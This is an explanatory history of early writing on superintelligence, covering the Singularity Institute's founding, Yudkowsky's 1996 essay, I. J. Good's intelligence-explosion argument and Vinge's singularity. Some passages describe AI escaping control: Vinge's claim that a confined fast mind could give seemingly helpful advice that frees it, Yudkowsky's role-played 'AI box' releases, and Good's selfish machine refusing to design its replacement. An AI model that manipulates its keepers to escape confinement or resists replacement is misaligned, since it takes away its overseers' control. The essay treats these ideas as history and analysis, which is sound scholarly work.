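# The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the early writers on superintelligence

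## Who were the people writing about superintelligence around 2000?

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American research organisation, with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. Its founders thought that within a few decades somebody could build a machine far more intelligent than any human, and that humanity's future would depend on what the machine did. Hardly anyone held both views in 2000. The people who did mostly knew each other from internet mailing lists, where they had been arguing about such machines for much of the 1990s.

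Their arguments use four terms. A *superintelligence* is a mind that far surpasses the best human minds in practically every intellectual activity. *Intelligence explosion* is the British statistician I. J. Good's name for a runaway process in which machines become smart enough to make themselves smarter, spot still more improvements to make, and quickly leave human intelligence far behind, as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues summarise it in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The relevant sense of *singularity* comes from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who used the word in *Technological Singularity* (1993) for the moment when technology creates "entities with greater-than-human intelligence", after which human forecasts stop working. A *seed AI*, in the institute's usage, is the program that could start an intelligence explosion. It is still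 below human level in many respects, but it can understand and rewrite its own design.

### Extropians and transhumanists

Transhumanists believe that people can and should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. They hope to live for centuries, to think faster and better, and perhaps to "upload" (move their minds from their brains to computers). The transhumanist philosopher Nick Bostrom traces the outlook to secular humanism. He says transhumanists need not be optimistic about technology, since the same inventions could do enormous harm, including causing the extinction of intelligent life.

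The Extropians were the most exuberant transhumanists of the decade. They named themselves after "extropy", a word they coined for the opposite of entropy, and their organisation was the Extropy Institute in California. Most were libertarians, and some wanted markets to replace the state. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) traced his own circle's background from science and engineering through libertarian science fiction to "transhumanist anarchocapitalism", and reported that everyone in the circle felt very strongly about attempts to hold technology back.

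They met mainly on the Extropians mailing list. In *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), Yudkowsky described the list's favourite topics as spectacular technology, futuristic science and psychology, anarcho-capitalist ethics, and sometimes heated debates about policy in the remote future. At its best, he thought, the list produced "sparkles of concentrated future shock". Some of the same people also met in person at gatherings of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that the engineer Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson had set up in 1986 to prepare the world for nanotechnology. Yudkowsky rushed out a new version of his AI design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, in time for the May 2000 gathering, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

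Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) was required reading. Drexler described molecule-sized machines that would build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. Readers who cared about AI concluded that such machines would let an AI build itself better hardware very quickly, and that they would also make terrible weapons. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to lead inevitably to a "planetwide and very short war", so he treated its arrival as the deadline for building AI.

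The circle read Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil on computing. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated how much computing a human brain does and extrapolated the trend in computer power to predict when machines would match it. Kurzweil, an inventor, extended the trend to technology as a whole. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes his "law of accelerating returns" as an exponential trend that, in his view, makes the singularity inevitable and near.

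Kurzweil and Vinge used the word "singularity" for different things. Kurzweil meant a period when progress becomes extremely fast. Vinge meant the arrival of a mind smarter than ours, which could happen whether progress was fast or slow. In 1996, Yudkowsky's idea of the singularity had quite a lot to do with Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip). He later told readers of his website to forget the word altogether, because the kind of singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law."

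### "Staring into the Singularity"

Yudkowsky was seventeen in the autumn of 1996, and self-taught. The magazine Maisonneuve (2010) later described him as "proud to not have a PhD", though the article names the wrong co-founder for the institute. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a post to the Extropians, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled growing up with Ed Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, a popular book about people with plans like these, and wanting to walk, uploaded, through his favourite worlds of science fiction. Then he borrowed a book by Vinge from the library and read on page 47 that human history would reach "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". He thought first that Vinge was right, and then that he had found his life's work.

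A few months later he put "Staring into the Singularity" on the web. It begins with a calculation, which the blogger Laurel Papworth (2005) copied out in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. Computing speed doubles every two years of work, because researchers have to design the faster chips. Those are subjective years, meaning years as the researchers experience them. The distinction makes no difference while the researchers are human. But once they are AIs running on the chips they design, each doubling in speed lets them fit the next two years of thought into half the calendar time.

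So the first doubling after AIs reach human level takes two years, the next takes one, and the next six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … has infinitely many terms but adds up to four years. If *t* is the number of years since AIs matched humans, their speed relative to the start is 4/(4 − *t*) at each doubling, which grows without limit as *t* approaches 4. This is a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. After ten doublings the AIs think 1,024 times as fast as they did at first, and less than a day and a half of the four years remains. At the ordinary pace, ten doublings take twenty years. Yudkowsky put in figures for the computers of the day and the brain's processing power and got the year 2021, though he added that he would personally "like to do it sooner."

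The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on the strong assumption that only thinking time delays the next chip. Real chips also need factories, materials and test runs, and none of these speeds up because the designer thinks faster. If every generation needs even a month in the factory, the series no longer converges and the speed never becomes infinite, though it can still climb at an alarming rate. The calculation also shows only that minds would get faster, which is a weaker result than showing that they would get better. A researcher with a thousand years to spend on a problem would be formidable, but Good and Vinge were imagining something stranger. The argument remained in use despite these problems, and a few years later Gordon Worley's *Singularitarian FAQ* introduced newcomers to the subject with the same loop, in which an AI designs a processor twice as fast as its own, moves onto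 it, and designs the next in half the time.

Yudkowsky (1996) announced the essay in *Sites* on 18 November but left out the calculation. He promised instead to emphasize "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human" and to explain why discussing life after the singularity was futile. A companion page, published the same day, stated "Algernon's Law", which says that any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net disadvantage in evolutionary terms, presumably because natural selection would otherwise have found it already. If that is right, no simple improvement to a healthy human brain comes without a drawback, and anyone who wants much greater intelligence has to accept a loss elsewhere or build it in another medium.

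The essay also had an ethical part, the "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to reach the singularity as fast as possible. Yudkowsky did not know whether life has an objective meaning, but he thought a superintelligence would be better placed to find out, so until somebody knew, the sensible thing was to create one. In December 1996, in *Re: Singularity-worship*, he argued that a superintelligence would also be ethical, because it could follow the same reasoning and would therefore look for the meaning and act on it. He called superintelligences "Powers", after the ones in Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. He thought that if human lives had objective meaning, the Powers would know and would leave us alone. He took this as a reason not to build rules of conduct like Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics into an AI, since the rules might backfire.

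The weak point is the assumption that a mind built with other goals would drop them on noticing the argument. Yudkowsky hedged on this in the post, and in September 1998 he conceded more, writing that he had got "large chunks" of the essay wrong. He was still sure the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that this ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms". His plans did not change. He estimated that his commitment to the singularity would stay about the same whether the chance of a bad outcome for humans was zero or 90 per cent.

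### From believer to activist

An Extropian who wrote as Mark Plus coined the word "Singularitarian" in 1991 for a person who believes in the concept of a singularity. Yudkowsky later used it for people who were doing something about the singularity, and he set up a mailing list for them before he had finished defining the word.

Yudkowsky announced the Singularitarian list on 5 April 1999 and set its opening for 11 April. (The charter gives the date as Sunday 11 March, and the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* repeats it, but 11 March 1999 was a Thursday.) He started the list in response to three complaints about the Extropians: they talked too little about what to do now, had nobody with the resources to do it, and wrote too many poor posts. He wanted AI researchers, science-fiction authors and internet tycoons to join. He vetted each applicant himself and admitted that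 his standards followed supply and demand. Singularitarians had plenty of brains but little money, so he was ready to relax the rules for "any random millionaire" with a passing interest. He intended most posts to be announcements. He sent discussions of philosophy, ethics and whether a given future was desirable back to the Extropians list, except for ethical objections to a specific proposal, though the group he founded would soon make the ethics of machines its whole subject.

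The definition followed on 1 January 2000 in "The Singularitarian Principles". Yudkowsky wrote that a Singularitarian is someone who thinks it desirable to create a greater-than-human intelligence by technology "and who works to that end". He acknowledged that this was a redefinition. The ending "-arian" now meant an advocate who acts, and "Singularity" now meant the event itself rather than the idea. He graded activism at 25 per cent for helping when a chance comes along, 50 for looking for chances, and 80 for planning and creating them.

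Activism was one of four principles that he treated as part of the definition of a Singularitarian. Another was some belief about the singularity, weak or strong. "Ultratechnology" required that the singularity be a natural event with technological causes, not something brought about by chanting. He feared that a public movement would attract mystics, and he meant to call them posers. "Globalism" required a Singularitarian to share whatever fate the rest of humanity gets. Someone who hopes to be the first uploaded mind and leave everyone else behind may be working towards a singularity but is not a Singularitarian, just as someone who wants liberty only for himself is not a libertarian.

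The other principles were "descriptive", opinions that a member could reject and still belong. They include Yudkowsky's main argument for building superintelligence quickly. He argued that any species that survives long enough will eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and can choose only which comes first. He thought it should be superintelligence, which can at least have a conscience. Delay would also mean more deaths, since 150,000 people die every day, and enforcing a delay would push the work into secret and probably into worse hands. A superintelligence might not have a conscience, though, so the argument depends on how likely it is to have one. Yudkowsky was willing to accept poor odds, and wrote that even if any superintelligence were certain to exterminate humanity, creating it might still be a goal that all of humanity could share.

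The surviving extended edition of the Principles dates from 19 April 2001, a day after the institute released a draft of *Creating Friendly AI*, its plan for an AI that would stay benevolent. The passages about "Friendly AI" are therefore probably additions, and the text of January 2000 was likely more reckless. Yudkowsky later moved the document to a part of his website named "obsolete". The word "Singularitarian" drifted back towards its first meaning. Kurzweil called a chapter of his 2005 bestseller "Ich bin ein Singularitarian", and other writers applied the term to anybody who predicts a singularity. According to the forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original activists rename themselves "Elder Singularitarians".

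### Shock levels and the SL4 list

Yudkowsky had also devised a scale for how much of the future a person can face calmly. Level 0 is present-day technology. Level 1 covers virtual reality and living to a hundred, level 2 covers travel to other planets and an end to ageing, and level 3 covers nanotechnology, uploading and human-level AI. Level 4 is the singularity. The Foresight Institute described the scale in *Yudkowskys scale of future shock levels* and told readers they had probably found their level when the ones below it seemed boring and the ones above it seemed flaky.

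People soon began using the scale to measure what fascinated them. In October 2000, Yudkowsky objected in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?* that it measured only what no longer shocked a person. A New Age enthusiast might love talk of cosmic transformation, but he thought anyone still impressed by the pyramids belonged at about minus three.

The scale gave its name to SL4 ("Shock Level Four"), the email list where much of the institute's early thinking took place. The first email was sent on 6 February 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The list covered superintelligent AI, transhumanism and the risk of human extinction, and newcomers could tell from its name that they had to be able to discuss such subjects without shock. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic focus" list as opposed to a "free speech"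 list, with moderators who preferred advanced questions to basic ones. This kept the standard of argument up, but it also made the list the wrong place for sceptics who wanted to reopen the basics.

### A small circle

Very few people were involved. Yudkowsky could expect to vet the whole founding membership of the Singularitarian list by hand in six days. According to its web page in 2004, when the institute was four years old, the SL4 chat room would always have "a dozen or more people" in it, and its users overlapped considerably with those of the Extropians' chat room, which ran on the same computer. Worley explained that Singularitarians wanted only people who could help, ideally by writing the seed AI, and had no interest in spreading their ideas to everyone. Outsiders would also have found the literature hard to follow. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, apologised that he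 had written it for readers who already knew the issues, and based it on another long document of his own.

Academic researchers in AI were mostly busy with narrower problems, such as chess, speech recognition and planning, and few of them asked in print what would follow if the field succeeded completely. The exceptions included Moravec, at Carnegie Mellon, and Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University and first presented his 1993 essay at a symposium sponsored by a NASA laboratory. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, had published the argument from ever-faster doublings in 1985, eleven years before Yudkowsky. But these were scattered papers and books, with no research programme behind them. As late as 2013, Yudkowsky wrote in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that there had been "very little attempt" to treat Good's 1965 thesis formally. He was introducing his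 own paper on the subject, so he was hardly a neutral judge, but he was agreeing with a 2010 survey by the researcher Anders Sandberg.

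## What did I. J. Good argue about machines that design machines?

During the Second World War, I. J. Good broke German codes at Bletchley Park with Alan Turing, and the two played chess and talked about intelligent machines. According to the IEEE Computer Society, Good was one of the seven people who helped design the Mark II version of Colossus, an early electronic computer, in 1943. In his footnotes, he traced the idea of an intelligence explosion to a book review he published in 1951.

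Good gave a fuller version of the argument at IBM in December 1958, at the end of a lecture on the perceptron, a simple artificial neural network meant to learn to tell shapes apart. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) said that once somebody had designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, it could design a better one, and an "explosion" would clearly follow. Machines would take over every problem in science and technology, and nobody would need to work. The result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled things. He thought it important to give them "the aim of serving human beings" but did not say how to do it.

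He also expected the change to be abrupt. He thought a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it neared a critical size, so the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore favoured research on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. The young Yudkowsky pictured the transition in much the same way, but wanted to reach the singularity as fast as possible.

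### From a lizard to a baby Newton

Three years later Good described the route to such a machine in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), a chapter in a book of scientific speculations. He noted that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, of which only about a million produced anything in human form. He inferred that most of the difficulty lies well below the human level. He thought the main problem was to match the latent intelligence, or capacity to learn, of a small lizard, which is "totally unable to play draughts" and, in his view, handicapped by its small brain.

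Good thought engineers could probably build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby for many times the cost of the lizard machine. A "further small percentage increase in cost" would take them to "the baby Newton and better". They would then educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a far larger and more economical one. At that point, Good wrote, science would develop explosively, meaning far faster than any science ever had. He expected big medical advances month after month, with human scientists perhaps reduced to a minor role.

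The step from baby to Newton is the most persuasive. Newton's brain was made of the same materials as everybody else's and needed no more resources to grow, so the difference between ordinary and extraordinary intelligence may well be small in engineering terms. The step from lizard to baby is weaker, because the time evolution took is a poor guide to how hard something is for engineers, who use other methods, and because Good simply assumed that a lizard's brain mainly needs to be bigger. Newton's existence also doesn't show that anything much cleverer would be easy to build.

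Good thought the machines would have to make useful political and economic suggestions, if only to make up for the overpopulation and unemployment they caused. A selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, but people could get round this by letting it improve itself, for example by growing. Machines could also communicate far faster than a human committee, and so act as a single machine. He thought there should eventually be only one of these "oracles", under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He was not worried that America and Russia might build the first two, because the machines would meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and presumably decide to join together. He called this a possible route to world government.

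Good guessed, "for what it is worth", that all this would happen in 1978. That was exactly 20 years after his IBM lecture, in which he had estimated that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half.

Good admitted that he might be wrong. Machine intelligence might have a ceiling, leaving people with machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for finding information, translating languages and producing uninspired music and poetry. The hope of an intelligence explosion would then rest on specially bred human geniuses. But he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. He suggested in a footnote that there might be one because a brain with too many neurons could face insurmountable organisational problems and become "mentally unbalanced", just as companies and countries can grow too large. He preferred more mundane explanations for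 the limits of human intelligence, such as the size of head a person can carry without becoming top-heavy.

### The argument of 1965

Good's often quoted argument about machines that design machines takes up only a few paragraphs of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), a long paper mostly about memory, meaning and the brain. The paper begins with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of an ultraintelligent machine. Good offered little support for this beyond saying that the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely and might solve problems "created by microbes and men". Part of the paper began as a talk in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis, which may explain why the claim seemed to need little defence.

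With its steps separated, the argument runs as follows:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, which by definition can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and so on.
5. Therefore there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
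6. Therefore the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the fourth step of the argument, repeating the process, is only implicit in Good's text.

Good defended the claim that people will build such a machine by answering an objection from the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be a waste of money, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. He gave no calculation, and the figure seems to rest on the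 same intuition as the baby Newton.

Good tried to estimate the value of an ultraintelligent machine. An economist had estimated John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at £100,000 million or more. Good suggested that the machine would be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", "although the sign is uncertain". Its value could be negative because the human race might become redundant. He doubted that anybody would invest more than a thousandth of a Keynes before seeing the machine work.

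### Why a neural network?

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network, with millions of units working at the same time. He estimated that a computer's components might operate a million times as fast as a neuron. But the human cerebral cortex has about five billion neurons, all able to work at once, so by a simple count a computer that imitated them one at a time would still be 5,000 times too slow. He therefore thought the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel". He left open a small chance that it would not, because the brain may use much of its capacity to compensate for unreliable neurons, and a machine with reliable parts could do without that extra capacity.

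A network could also learn language as a child does, through reward and correction, so its designers would not have to solve every problem about meaning first. But Good had noticed by 1962 that a machine trained this way is liable to make decisions "whose logic was not fully understood" by its builders. He expected to understand even less of the later machines, since ultraintelligent machines would design them.

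### Does an explosion follow?

A machine better than any human at everything would also be a better designer than any human, but it might not be able to improve much on itself. Good's phrase "even better machines" could mean machines better than people could have designed, or machines better than the one that designed them. An intelligence explosion requires the second.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplied a connecting step in the argument. If a machine is a better designer than humans, it can design a better machine than the best that humans can design. If humans designed it, it is no better than their best, so it can design a machine better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each later machine. The argument assumes that more intelligence always makes a better design possible, which would be false once a ceiling was reached. It also does not establish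 how large the improvements would be.

How intelligent the machines become depends on how much each one improves on the last. If the first machine scores 100 on some scale of intelligence, and each machine designs one that scores 10 per cent higher than itself, the score after fifty redesigns is above 11,700. If the first redesign instead adds 10 points and each later one adds half as much as the one before, no machine ever reaches 120, even though each still designs a better machine than itself, as Good said it would.

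The argument therefore has a hidden premise, that each gain in intelligence brings enough extra design skill to keep up with the growing difficulty of the next gain. Chalmers calls a version of this the proportionality thesis, and thought that denying it was perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument. When 27 authors commented on his paper for a philosophy journal, he was mildly disappointed that none of them concentrated on the thesis. Later critics have done so, including the philosopher Thorstad, who argues that the growth assumptions behind the singularity have too little support. A reply, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but holds that self-improvement could still quickly change what AI systems can do, in ways that matter for safety. Recent growth models depend on the same premise. In *Efficiency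 vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an explosion occurs only if the returns to research stay above a threshold.

Good came closest to the problem in his footnote about oversized brains. In the main text, he discussed a ceiling low enough to keep machines from ever matching a gifted human. He did not discuss a ceiling somewhere above Newton, which would let the explosion begin and then stop it. Chalmers thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the limits of what physics allows. If he is right, physics allows much greater intelligence than ours, but we still don't know how hard each step up would be.

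A smaller gap in the definition is that it compares the machine with one man at a time, although no single person designs a modern computer. A machine could surpass each of its designers and still design computers more slowly than all of them together, with their factories and accumulated experience. Good could have replied that "far surpass" allows a wide margin, or that people could build many such machines and connect them, as he had proposed in 1962. Either reply would probably be enough, but the second makes the explosion depend on how many machines people can afford to build.

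Chalmers also divided the ascent into three steps: machines as intelligent as an average human, then machines more intelligent than any human, and then machines as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. He predicted each step only if there were no "defeaters", such as disasters, a lack of interest in building the machines, or active prevention. Good addressed each step, using the lizard for the first, the doubled cost for the second, and the machine designer for the third. His "unquestionably" is too strong for any of them, since he called the doubled cost only "fairly probable" and the absence of a ceiling only "odds on".

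### From "survival" to "extinction"

People who quote Good often leave out his condition that the machine be docile. The documentary film-maker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, complains that writers usually omit both this condition and the opening sentence about survival. Chalmers ended his quotation with a full stop just before the condition. Good himself dropped it when he restated the argument in his conclusions.

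Good wanted the machine to tell people how to control it, but they could rely on its advice only if it were already on their side. A docile first machine might still help people control later, more dangerous ones, but they would have to make the first one docile without help, and Good had no method for that beyond the good intentions of his IBM lecture. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he proposed starting an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines. Yudkowsky and the Atkinses founded their institute thirty years later, at first for a different purpose.

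In 1998, the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. After his death in 2009, his former assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave Barrat a copy. In the biography, Good quoted his sentence about the survival of man, explained that he had written it during the Cold War, and said that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'".

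Barrat calls this a U-turn, which fits the opening sentence of 1965 but is less fair to Good, who had mentioned extermination in 1959 and an uncertain sign in 1965. He did not withdraw his argument for an intelligence explosion. Gray (2023), in *The human era is ending*, says Good changed his mind because he feared that machines would rewrite their own programming and slip out of human control. Good's stated reason was international competition, which he thought would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. In 1962 he had expected the American and Russian machines to end their countries' rivalry by joining together. Now he wrote that "we are lemmings" and expected rivalry between countries to keep everyone building the machines.

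## What did Vernor Vinge mean by the singularity?

Good's argument stops at the point where machines have left human intelligence far behind. Vernor Vinge argued that people could say very little about the world after that. In January 1983 he wrote in the magazine *Omni* that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a kind of singularity, "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reprints the passage. Vinge was partly describing a problem for science-fiction writers like himself. He thought they could no longer set a realistic story more than a century ahead unless they put a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

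Vinge first used the term in 1982, on a panel at an AI conference at Carnegie Mellon. In a 2008 interview published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), he recalled meeting Moravec there. Moravec agreed with everything except the word, saying that people who took part in the change would find it smooth and that he intended to "ride that curve". Vinge used the word for a limit on what unimproved humans can foresee, and he granted in the interview that his claim might be moot if people became smarter along the way.

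### Four routes past the human level

In March 1993 Vinge and Moravec were among the keynote speakers at a symposium on exploring space over the next thousand years, according to NASA (1993). Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, told this audience that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "the human era will be ended" shortly after. He would be surprised, he added, if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He described four ways it could come about:

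- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
- People and computers become so closely connected that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

All but the last depend largely on better computer hardware, and Vinge based his dates mainly on hardware's steady improvement over the previous few decades.

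Vinge expected progress to become much faster once greater minds drove it, and argued from an analogy with evolution. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests each design in the real world. Humans can simulate possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. He thought that minds running such simulations at much higher speeds would be as far from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

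The step to human intelligence was enormous, so the analogy is a fair reason to take another such step seriously. But one earlier case is weak evidence of how large the next step would be. Thinking can replace trial and error only when the thinker already knows enough to simulate the problem. A brilliant researcher with poor data about a disease still has to run experiments and wait for the results.

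Vinge also described how he might be wrong. At a workshop in August 1992, some researchers thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's computing power, and most agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, so computers could be ten billion times less powerful than the brain. If they were right, Vinge expected hardware to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody would be able to automate the increasingly complex design work. People would have some very powerful machines, but nothing would ever "wake up". He thought this would look like a golden age but would also be the end of progress.

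### What nobody can forecast

Vinge borrowed "singularity" from mathematics and physics, where it can mark a place at which a simple model fails and a more complicated one must replace it. He expected forecasts to fail because humans would no longer be the ones doing the inventing. In replies to critics, he stressed that he did not expect anything to become infinite, as computing speed does in Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation. In the 2008 interview, Vinge compared people after the singularity to a goldfish trying to understand the interview.

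Yudkowsky (2007) illustrated the strong version of the claim with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To predict Deep Blue's moves, you would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue. But a poor player can predict that Deep Blue will beat him. Similarly, somebody who knew a superintelligence's goals might predict a good deal about the outcome without knowing how the superintelligence would achieve it. Vinge's claim is therefore much more convincing about particular inventions than about the eventual outcome.

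Yudkowsky was trying to separate three ideas that people were running together under one word:

| School | Advocates | Central claim | What it implies for forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Kurzweil | Technological change feeds on itself and follows smooth, usually exponential curves | People can date new inventions fairly precisely |
| Event horizon | Vinge | Technology will soon produce minds smarter than any human | Nobody can foresee what happens afterwards |
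| Intelligence explosion | Good, Yudkowsky | Smarter minds use their intelligence to make themselves smarter still | Progress breaks away from earlier trends |

The modest versions of these claims support each other, but Yudkowsky pointed out that the strong versions conflict. Kurzweil extrapolates trends and dates the singularity to 2045, as LessWrong notes. Extending the same curves to 2099 assumes that smarter-than-human machines will not change the trend, which contradicts Good, and that a human can predict what those machines will do, which contradicts Vinge.

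Vinge's essay draws on all three ideas. He used the hardware trend for his dates and quoted Good on the intelligence explosion, but he wrote that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". If machines became somewhat smarter than people and then stopped improving, Vinge's singularity would have arrived without an intelligence explosion. An explosion could still be predictable in some respects. Chalmers uses "singularity" as another name for Good's explosion, so readers have to check which meaning a writer intends.

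Yudkowsky credited Vinge with coining the word in this sense, though Vinge pointed to an earlier use. In a 1958 tribute to John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress becoming too fast to follow, without any superhuman mind.

### A dog's mind at high speed

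Vinge distinguished *weak superhumanity*, a human-like mind that runs faster, from *strong superhumanity*, a better kind of mind. He admitted that it was hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like. To show the difference, he asked readers to imagine a dog whose brain had been sped up enormously, and doubted that "a thousand years of doggy living" would give it any human insight.

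Vinge complained that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, which is only faster than a human mind. Yudkowsky assumed the same three years later in his series of ever-shorter doublings. A very fast human would be much more useful than a very fast dog, because humans can do science. Vinge's essay doesn't settle whether fast humans could work out how to build a better kind of mind.

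Vinge guessed that strongly superhuman minds would probably exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows and could copy and merge parts of themselves, so it might be unclear where one ended and another began. An immortal mind that stayed the same size would come to resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years, and one that kept growing might eventually have little in common with the person it used to be. He concluded that the new era would be too different to fit our ideas of good and evil, which assume separate, unchanging minds.

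### Bans, confinement and rules

Vinge thought that if the singularity could happen, it would. Even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it, work would continue, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. A country that banned the research would only ensure that somebody else got there first. Good expressed much the same view in his late remark about lemmings. Both men assumed that rivals could not make and enforce an agreement. That assumption is more plausible when the work is cheap and easy to hide than when it needs huge, conspicuous facilities.

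Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results safely. Vinge thought this "intrinsically impractical". A mind that ran a million times faster than its keepers would have a year to think during every half-minute of theirs. He was sure that, given enough time, it could give them advice that looked helpful but also set it free. Yudkowsky later tried out the idea in role-played "AI box" conversations. He played the confined AI, and some of the people playing guards agreed to release him. Keepers could protect themselves by ignoring everything the machine told them, but then they would have little reason to build it.

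Vinge again cited competition in objecting to built-in rules, such as Asimov's Laws of Robotics. He thought any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less capable than unrestricted ones, so people competing with each other would prefer the dangerous kind. This depends on how much the rules would reduce a machine's ability, which Vinge did not estimate. If the reduction were small, or if buyers disliked machines that might turn on them, people could prefer the safer kind.

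Vinge thought the result of the singularity could be "pretty bad". Human extinction was one possibility, but perhaps not the most frightening, since superhuman minds might keep human-like ones as components, some only to process signals. He offered a "Meta-Golden Rule" as comfort: treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He remembered hearing it from I. J. Good in the 1960s but could not find a source. Most of his friends did not believe in the rule, and it is hard to say what a superior mind would gain by following it.

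### Intelligence amplification

Vinge thought that even if nobody could prevent the singularity, people might influence how it began. He compared it to an avalanche, which a small push can set off, and hoped some pushes would be better than others. He wanted people to take more seriously the route of *intelligence amplification* (IA), which means using computers, networks and biology to make humans smarter. He did not want to cut AI research, and expected advances in either field to help the other.

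Vinge thought intelligence amplification (IA) was very likely an easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI, because the hardest problems in developing a human mind have already been solved, while an AI researcher has to work out what a mind is and then build one. He reckoned that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments, and designing software that would help a group of colleagues work as a single "combination organism". He thought the internet was progressing fastest and might bring on the singularity before anything else.

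Vinge thought direct connections to the brain would be harder. A link carrying 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke patients. One into the optic nerve might carry a million, but surgeons would have to place a huge web of electrodes very precisely. The brain might adapt better if the electrodes were present as it formed, so he proposed experiments on animal embryos.

Vinge had hoped to find a clearly safer approach, but conceded that he had not. He warned that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and that humans carry millions of years of evolutionary baggage that makes them treat competition as deadly. A creature built from scratch, he wrote, might be much more benign than one based on "fang and talon". The main attraction of his proposal is that we have some idea what an enhanced human would want, but what we know includes this hostility to competitors.

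### The debate of September 1998

The economist Robin Hanson thought conversations about the singularity were too unfocused for anyone to examine the idea properly. He explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version alone. Thirteen did, including Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Good was also invited but didn't comment. Vinge replied, and everyone then argued for two weeks on the Extropians mailing list.

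Unlike the doubters Vinge was used to, this group mostly accepted that machines could match humans. They objected to his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. Hanson argued that the goldfish was a bad comparison because a goldfish cannot think abstractly at all, whereas a creature with human powers of thought should be able to understand higher minds at least in a general way, if slowly. He complained that the word "unknowable" had become "a mental block" for clever people who might otherwise have thought about the subject. Bostrom added that if we could know nothing about the world after the singularity, we would have no reason to try to make it go well.

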